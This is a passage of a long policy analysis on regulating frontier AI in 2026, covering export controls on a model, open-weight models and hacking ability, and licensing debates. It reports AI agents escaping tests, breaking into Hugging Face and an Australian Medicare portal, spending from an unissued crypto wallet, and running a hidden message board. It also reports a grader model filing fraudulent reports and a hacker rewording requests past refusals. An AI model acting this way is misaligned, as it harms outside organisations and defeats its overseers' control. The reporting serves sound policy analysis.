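The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic lists four: giving the government early access to new models and their safeguards when the models advance abilities relevant to national security, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and helping develop a voluntary industry standard. It describes these as a mix of existing practice and new proposals.

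Anthropic also began drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale is based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. A regulator could use such a scale to decide in advance when to intervene, but would have reason to be wary of one drafted by the companies it regulates.

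### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI received no such letter. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, only a small group of partners would have it at first. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the White House approved about 20 organisations. The list was not public, and nobody could apply to join it. Altman called the restriction "bad news", and OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

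The executive order had called for a voluntary framework by 1 August. The White House says it finished one on time but has described it only in general terms. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the administration has not disclosed what the framework contains, which companies take part or what legal authority it has. Allen's organisation, Protect Democracy, sued four government bodies on 1 September to obtain these details.

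The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain because AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before launch and could lose such access.

### Is this licensing?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked in the Trump administration, argued as soon as the order appeared that its voluntary programme would in practice be compulsory licensing. By 26 June he thought he had been proved right. He wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Ball was about to join OpenAI, whose model the government had just restricted, but people with no such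 connection made the same complaint. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had hired none of the experts it needed and was running an "almost vibes-based system".

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner, who also wrote the October article, objects mainly to secret power over which models are released. He imagines a president naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. He also suspects a grudge against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for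 mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June directive as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out.

The administration still calls the scheme voluntary, but Kessler made it sound less so in July. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI disliked the delay to GPT-5.6 but accepted it two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, which is the best evidence that this threat works. A developer that expects such a letter if it refuses has much the same incentive to comply as one that needs a licence.

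Some critics oppose government vetting in any form. The James Madison Institute, which favours limited government, argues that an administration that controls a developer's access to revenue can demand concessions, including over what a model may say. The Just Security article on the "chokepoint state" is more concerned with alliances between officials and large companies, which can use their influence to become trusted partners while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce both dangers, though a formal licensing system still protected the broadcasters in Wheeler's example from competition.

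Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed giving the government binding power to block the release of models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Transformer agrees that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls what happened in June the worst version of it, because it was arbitrary and came after customers had begun to rely on the model. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI asks for mandatory incident reports, power to investigate, more visibility into internal deployment, and response powers defined before the next emergency.

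### The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, provided that the executive branch discloses the decision, that courts can review it and, perhaps, that Congress can overturn it. He sees two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)). According to an opinion article in CyberScoop, the bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order developers to add a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, but probably wouldn't solve the problem of unpredictable agents. Still, an order to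 suspend a system would have suited the June case better than export law did. The government could have said openly that it wanted Fable withdrawn, and a court could have judged that decision without first deciding whether a chatbot's answer is an export.

### Which faults belong to licensing?

A statute could fix much of what went wrong in June. Like the NRC's rules, it could set public criteria. It could also give the developer a hearing and apply the same test to its competitors. The nationality rule came from export law, and a statute could drop it. Checks on individuals, like those for select agents, could let the government approve a Canadian who repairs hospital software and refuse an American convicted of fraud.

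The number of users would remain a problem under any statute. Officials can vet a few hundred partners for Mythos, much as they vet laboratories that hold pathogens, but they cannot vet hundreds of millions of Fable users, many of whom reach it through another company's software. The safety of a product sold to the public depends on whether its safeguards work, and somebody has to test them. The June dispute ended with Anthropic repairing the product, not with the Commerce Department licensing Fable's users, so the licence requirement served mainly to pressure the company.

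Any list of approved users also leaves out people who need the model for defence. Under the June order, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get help, including access to covered models. They are unlikely to be chosen early for a short private list, and they could not apply to join the one OpenAI used. Published rules would let them apply, but vetting them would take time.

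How long a restriction is useful depends on how soon competitors catch up. In an article summarised by the Berkman Klein Center, the security expert Bruce Schneier assumes that other leading developers are at most a few months behind Mythos and that open models are less than a year behind. Epoch AI's estimate of seven months, counted from April, gives a date of about November. That is long enough to repair some important software, which was the purpose of Glasswing. The official's "few weeks" of extra protection for government computers may also have been worthwhile if agencies used them well. The case for keeping Fable from the public for those weeks was weaker. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone could get the abilities in the Amazon report from Kimi K2.7, whose Chinese developer did not need an American licence.

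## Encryption software and open-weight models: restricting what can be copied

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours in June 2026 because the model ran only on computers that the company or its partners controlled. Once people have copied software, nobody can withdraw it. The United States spent much of the 1990s trying to keep strong encryption software from leaving the country, and many of the questions in that dispute now apply to open-weight models.

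### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War its buyers were mostly armed forces and governments, and American export law classed all of it as a munition, whatever its purpose. According to Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, a company needed a separate licence for each export. The licence had to name the product and the customer, but companies that sold through resellers often did not know who the final customer was. Approval took weeks or months, and officials could refuse even if the buyer could get equally good encryption elsewhere.

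In 1992 the government agreed to approve some products faster if their keys had no more than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a personal computer of the time could try in about a month. The government's standard for sensitive but unclassified data used 56 bits, which would have taken the same computer about 5,500 years.

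The export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A stronger version of a product for Americans was expensive to maintain, had to work with the weaker one, and made it obvious to foreign customers that they were getting the inferior version.

Diffie and Landau judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years, although they opposed it and their employer, Sun Microsystems, sold computers abroad. Keeping encryption rare helped American intelligence agencies because encrypted messages stood out, and the agencies have a fraction of a second to decide whether an intercepted message is worth recording. The public can't tell how much useful intelligence this produced. Some of the harm outlasted the controls. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys made for export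 in the 1990s, and that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using them.

### Printed code and the courts

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, whose keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, but the government dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop it. Rules issued in 1996 required exporters to have a licence for encryption source code on a floppy disk but not for the same code on paper.

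Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of instructions in English and, at first, even his academic paper. He sued, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favour. Its opinion, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), compares source code to a mathematician's equations and concludes that the First Amendment protects it as speech because cryptographers write it for each other to read.

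The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that lets officials block speech before publication. Courts accept these only with strict safeguards, and the export rules had hardly any. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had no deadline after referring an application to the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The judges also quoted a complaint from the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that software sellers avoided criticising the process because they were at the regulators' mercy.

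The government argued that source code differs from other speech because it can control a computer. The judges replied that speech that also has a function is still protected. They did not decide whether this applies to object code, the form that computers run.

The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, ruled in April 2000 on a suit by Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. It agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but said national security can sometimes justify restricting it. The court sent the case back to a lower court because the rules had changed.

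Neither case settled whether the licences were constitutional. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion so that it could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government gave up most of the controls on 14 January 2000. Companies could then export widely sold products with keys of any length after a single review, and people who published free source code only had to notify the government. Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which created demand for encryption, and to open-source software, which often had no single maker whom officials could hold responsible.

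### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights for the first time. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule mainly limited exports of advanced chips, but also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Nobody could export these weights to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia. In most other countries, only companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

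The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since foreigners could already download something better. The exemption for open models had the odd result that a developer needed permission to send its weights to one company in Brazil but not to publish them worldwide, even though publication is the one transfer that nobody can reverse.

In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule, calling it "overly complex". Seven Republican senators had argued that it would drive other countries to cheap Chinese substitutes, much as the computer industry had warned about foreign encryption. The rule ended too early for anyone to learn whether licences for weights could work.

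### How far behind are open models?

The senators' warning would matter less if open models were many years behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the day each open model's weights became public with the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a combined index of benchmarks. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

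Open models are further behind in hacking, by six to seven months according to an October 2026 estimate from Epoch AI (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had scored 162 and 165 in April (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

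Britain's AISI got similar results from its own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open-weight and frontier models at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equally good at attacking three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 was released in June, so anyone could download a model with comparable hacking ability about five months later.

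The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose the government licenses a closed model with a new hacking ability, and an open model matches it *L* months later. Licensed defenders get access after *d* months and then need *T* months to find the flaws, repair them and get the repairs to users. Attackers who rely on open models can exploit the flaws for

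max(0, *d* + *T* − *L*) months

If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, attackers and defenders start together and the flaws stay open for *T* months. With a lead of six months, the results are:

| Time needed for repairs | Exposure with no licence | With a licence, if defenders start at once | With a licence, if defenders wait two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | None | None |
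| 6 months | 6 months | None | 2 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 18 months | 20 months |

The licence is most useful for software that its makers can fix within the lead, such as a browser that updates itself. It does much less for a router or hospital machine that nobody updates for years. If officials take longer than *L* to admit defenders, the licence makes matters worse. The calculation leaves out attackers who steal the closed model or get access by deceiving its developer. It also treats the lead as a single event, but a scheme that covered each new model would keep criminals who use open models about six months behind defenders.

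Defenders can use the time to search widely used software for flaws, as Anthropic's partners did in Project Glasswing. But publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In an experiment described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Working alone in a closed test environment, the model turned them into attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Each attack was a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. The same method did not work on Chrome. Software makers would therefore do well to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and installing it on users' machines, whether or not anyone licenses AI models.

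A closed model's developer can also watch for misuse and ban users, which is impossible once people run the weights themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. But closed models don't always stop criminals. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus flagged nine, and he got round each refusal by rewording the request. A licence that required an identity check might have stopped him, though he could have switched to an open model.

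### Chips, hosting and China's proposed controls

A programmer could write Snuffle alone, but training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips. Because chips are physical objects, governments can control them more like radioactive sources than like software. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Yet Chinese companies published the best open models, only months behind the American leaders. Chip controls may have kept Chinese companies from catching up, but so far they have not given American companies a lead of years.

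Governments can also act after a developer publishes a model's weights. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which runs the model and sells access. A government could ban companies in its territory from hosting a particular model, or require them to check their customers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

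A hosting ban would inconvenience a criminal with little money more than a foreign intelligence service, which can buy its own hardware. Even the criminal might not be delayed for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. A ban would also hurt hospitals and firms that choose an open model to keep their data private. When American officials and companies discussed restricting Chinese models in July 2026, Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused Anthropic of opposing a ban only in name while wanting to prohibit whatever makes open models good.

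China could do more to restrict open models than any American hosting rule, because its companies publish the strongest ones. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers running restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The exemption resembles the Diffusion Rule's, but officials could still refuse exports under the simpler licensing.

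If China stopped all open releases, Ergo would be the best new open model, and by Raschka's figures the overall gap would widen from about three months to about six. People would keep the copies of Kimi they already had.

### Are weights speech?

An American law requiring a licence to publish weights would probably face a challenge like Bernstein's. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They support constraints on dangerous AI, and expect courts to accept a licensing scheme with proper procedures even if the weights are speech. They see administrative law as a bigger obstacle, because Congress would have to pass a new statute and the agency it empowered might write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

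Mark and Scher say the Ninth Circuit "disclaimed the notion that object code is speech", but the judges expressly took no position on whether it is. This matters because weights resemble object code more than source code. Nobody can read billions of decimals and learn an idea from them as a cryptographer could from Snuffle. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and test them, and the judges rejected the argument that a program loses protection because it performs a function. A court could also consider what a model produces. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and that the government should not decide what a model may output. Even if he is right, the file that produces the output might not be speech.

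In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but still recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections. The *Bernstein* opinion suggests that these would be clear criteria, a short deadline for officials and quick access to a court. The June 2026 directive was a private letter with no published standard, so it would have done badly on such a test.

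### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should not rely on nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They expect such limits to fail as the knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper. Concentrating AI in a few companies also creates single points of failure, so one leak could expose a society that has prepared no other defence. They prefer resilience, which means making attacks less likely to succeed and damage easier to repair. For example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can check the sender and block a suspicious link. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

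Uren reaches a similar conclusion about hacking. He thinks governments can't keep dangerous models from criminals and should prepare for everyone to have a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that much of this has already happened, though a model that size needs more than an ordinary desktop computer.

Events since April offer a partial test. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights had leaked. He thought GLM-5.3, which had been available for over a month, was as capable as Mythos Preview, and he saw little public evidence of serious harm. Epoch AI scored GLM-5.3 slightly lower, so his comparison was a little generous.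 A wave of critical software flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word, and he expects expensive repairs and a period of instability. So far, this evidence supports resilience more than the predictions of disaster. But defenders had months of work with closed models before GLM-5.3 appeared, so it does not show what an open release in April would have done.

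The strongest answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that resilience takes time to build, and publishing weights is irreversible. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can repair the safeguards or switch the model off while defenders catch up. AISI points out that a developer who releases the weights permanently loses these options. A society that relies on resilience will sometimes misjudge how well prepared it is, and it can correct this more easily while the model is still closed.

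This is a good argument for restricting the most capable models for a few months and using that time for repairs. It is a weaker argument for licences that last for years, because the open models are released anyway. Even a short delay depends on every leading developer keeping its weights closed, which an American regulator can require of Amazon but not of Moonshot or Z.ai.

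## AI agents that escaped during testing: harm before release

A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still lose control of what the model does. In 2026 AI agents at several companies broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were still training or testing them. This harm happened before release, whereas product regulation mostly assumes that harm begins when a product reaches its users.

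### What the developers disclosed

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an internal evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of the platform's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also accessed login credentials and some internal data. OpenAI later conceded that it had seen early signals that could have led it to respond sooner.

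Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems in tests before release. Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet and attacked three organisations, and the company later found another incident in its records. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that models had also gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests run by two outside partners. Testers sometimes lower a model's safeguards on purpose to measure what it can do, so tests meant to reveal a danger before release can themselves cause harm.

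OpenAI began publishing such cases on a dedicated page, which listed 19 by 16 October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. On 26 June a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September.

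The 19 cases are only those that OpenAI found and chose to publish. In September Fortune (2026) described agents that had run their own message board on a German wiki, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's reply that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (behaviour the developer did not authorise or want) during training and testing. Later that month, Michael Parekh, citing Axios, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many may be trivial, but outsiders can't check whether they are.

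### The Medicare breach

The best-documented case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After its attempt to get non-public data from one Australian health agency failed, it got into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia.

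The agent retrieved public and non-public files, including parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or login credentials, deleted data, or kept its access.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Days since the breach | Event |
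|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August, at the latest | 54 | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | 84 | Staff find the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | 88 | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a flaw |
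| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told |
| 24 September | 97 | The government makes the breach public |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI had known for at least 29 days before it sent the email, and during that time anyone else could have found the same flaw. The government caused some of the delay too, since the news took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

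### Why there was no product to inspect

When the agent entered the portal, OpenAI had not offered it for sale or declared an intended purpose for it, so inspectors had no product to examine and there were no customers to complain. An outsider could not have rented the agent and tested it the way the researcher who exposed Volkswagen tested a car on a public road.

Kwon and Casper (2026) described the problem in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* in January, before any of these incidents became public. They argue that AI laws inherited three assumptions from product regulation: that development and deployment are separate phases, that risk comes mainly from outside users, and that duties begin when a product enters the market. A company's internal systems often have fewer safeguards than the versions it sells, and more access to its code and computers. They also change without a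 formal release. Staff might assess a system in January, then retrain it and connect it to new tools every day through February. By March it could be much more capable, even though no single change had seemed large enough to report.

Even a law on internal deployment might have missed the 2026 incidents, because many of the escaped agents were still in training or evaluation. Kwon and Casper use "internal deployment" for systems that already do useful work inside a company, which they distinguish from development. Developers also have a reason to connect agents to the real internet at this earlier stage, because a model that recognises an artificial test may behave differently.

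Howard objects to regulating development on the grounds that a model cannot do harm until someone uses it. That is still literally true after these incidents, since OpenAI was running the agents. But it was running them to train and test them, so a rule that applied only to finished applications would have come too late. On this point the incidents support Anderljung and colleagues, who wanted some controls to begin before deployment.

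### Does the EU's research exemption cover an escape?

The European Commission is trying to use the AI Act against the two companies. In October, its AI Office asked both for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's first requests to leading developers covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

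On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Some lawyers think the Act does not cover these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The agents escaped during tests, so on this reading the Commission has no case. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The voluntary code of practice extends risk assessment to "the entire model lifecycle", including development. But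 Kwon and Casper point out that the code applies only to models the Act already covers, so it cannot by itself make the Act apply to an exempt model.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the Commission another way to argue that the Act applies. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Under one of its recitals (explanatory passages), a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once it is part of a system in service. If OpenAI's staff were already using a model in their work when it escaped from a test, the Commission could argue that the exemption had ended. Pistillo accepts that activity before any deployment falls outside the Act, but considers it unclear which activities that includes.

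A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers systems built and used only for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly and compares it with EU chemicals law, which has lighter rules for scientific research done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. A commercial model would be unlikely to qualify, because its developer is also working towards a product.

Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". The Medicare agent was working with real websites, which supports the Commission's case. However, the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in fits that definition poorly. The lawyers therefore seem to have the better argument for a model that nobody had yet put to work, and the Commission for one that staff were already using. The exemption makes sense if research stays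 in the laboratory, and legislators could restore that condition by limiting the exemption to tests that the developer has properly contained.

### OpenAI's pauses and containment rules

OpenAI changed its practices before any regulator required it to. In August it paused some training of its Astra model for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold. In an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Altman said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

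*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes the rules that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. The reviewers consider a safety case, like the one California requires for driverless cars.

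Containment also helps product inspection. If a model cannot affect outside systems until staff or customers use it, someone can examine it at a definite point before it can do much harm. Containment does not make the model behave well, however. On 6 October, after training had resumed, an AI model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that such graders contributed to the Hugging Face breach by rewarding earlier agents whose cheating they had missed. If he is right, part of the fault lay in the training process, which a test of the finished model might not reveal.

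OpenAI can also relax its own rules. A company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up, and nobody outside has to approve its decision to resume.

### What existing law can prevent

Opponents of new regulation can reply that hacking is already illegal, whether the software that does it is on sale or still in a laboratory. Data-protection law also applies, and a victim can sue for negligence. The AI Act's research exemption leaves these laws in place. The known damage has been modest so far, and OpenAI tightened its containment without being fined, which suggests that publicity and the fear of lawsuits may be enough.

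These laws have gaps when an agent acts without instructions. Hacking offences usually require someone to have intended the unauthorised access, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI told the agent to break into Medicare's portal. Data-protection law mainly covers personal information, which the agent apparently did not reach. A negligence claim would be more promising, but the damages might barely exceed the cost of repairing the portal, too little to influence a company of OpenAI's size.

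Victims also have to learn of the harm before they can seek compensation. Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, which had found it by searching its own old records. Heavy penalties for what such a search finds could discourage developers from searching. Existing law can compensate people for harm that is discovered and encourage some caution, but it does not require developers to contain their tests or search their records.

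### Reports, inspections and licences to train

Mandatory incident reports would be the easiest remedy to introduce. If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within 72 hours of recording the breach, the agency would have known by 15 August, 26 days sooner. A named government contact would have saved more time. But OpenAI took about eight weeks to record the breach, and a deadline that starts with discovery would not have shortened that delay, so the law would also need to require monitoring. OpenAI says it now monitors all its evaluation traffic and all its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from graded attempts. The law would also have to define what to report, since the message board on the German wiki did not look like an ordinary security breach. Reports help others avoid the same mistake, but they are made after the first victim has been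 harmed.

Inspectors could act earlier. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what an internal system does, for example whether the company relies on it or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. They acknowledge that regulators would struggle to verify this. A threshold based on computing power would be easier to check but could cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. They also note that a regulator may need information to show that the law covers a system, but cannot demand that information until it has shown this. A legal right to enter the leading developers' premises would help, because everyone knows who those developers are.

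Inspectors could not read billions of test runs. The EU unit that took up its new powers in August had 36 people, according to The Next Web. Containment is much easier to inspect than a model's goals. An engineer can check whether the training computers have a route to the internet, and can order a halt and time how long it takes. These checks would have to cover outside testers as well as developers, and training as well as use by staff.

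A licence to train, like the permission proposed in *Certified Safe*, would let a regulator require containment before a training run begins and stop the run if containment fails. It would also bind competitors, so a careful company would not fall behind by pausing. But an agency issuing such licences in early 2026 would probably have approved OpenAI and Anthropic, which had more money and safety staff than most developers. Licensing also did not prevent the Dugway laboratory from shipping live anthrax for about a decade.

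The useful part of the licence would be its conditions, and a law could impose the same conditions on every developer of capable agents without making them wait for permission. Combined with inspections and prompt reports, that law would probably achieve most of what a licence could for breaches like those of 2026. A licence adds the power to refuse a training run in advance, which matters more if a single escape could do irreparable damage.

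## American state laws: regulating models, uses or companies

Three American states have passed laws that impose conditions on the leading AI developers without requiring them to get permission first. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. State legislators had already tried regulating any sufficiently large model, as well as anyone who used AI for important decisions.

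### SB 1047 and the compute threshold

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which Howard criticised in his essay that year. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care and to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages if a developer's failure to take reasonable care led to such a harm.

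Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it ignored whether a system would be used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. The bill would have applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, while exempting small specialised models that were just as dangerous.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise the compute threshold. They accept that laws often need a rough proxy, but think this one is failing. No research had shown that models above 10²⁶ operations were especially dangerous, and the bill's supporters mostly defended the figure as a way to catch the generation after GPT-4. That same autumn OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. It did better when given more computing power and time to answer a question, which a count of training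 operations doesn't measure. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

Training compute is also becoming harder to count. Learning to predict text once took about 99% of it, but by 2025 observers estimated that later training took 10–20%. A law has to specify whether the total includes the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a run that crashed and restarted from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning while people use it, the law must also define when training ends. States could set different rules on these points, and developers could arrange their training to stay just under the limit.

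Legislators could instead base the trigger on dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that nobody agrees on how to measure these, and that developers would have a reason not to look for them. They also concede that the most powerful models of the next few years would probably exceed any compute threshold set in 2025. Their main long-term objection is that a fixed threshold will catch more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. Compute is therefore a poor measure of danger, but it can work as a first filter if the law adds a second test.

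### Use rules in Texas and Colorado

HB 1709, which the Texas legislature considered in early 2025, would have regulated uses of AI. Developers, distributors and business users would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to a job or to services such as banking. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that it included small choices leading up to a larger one.

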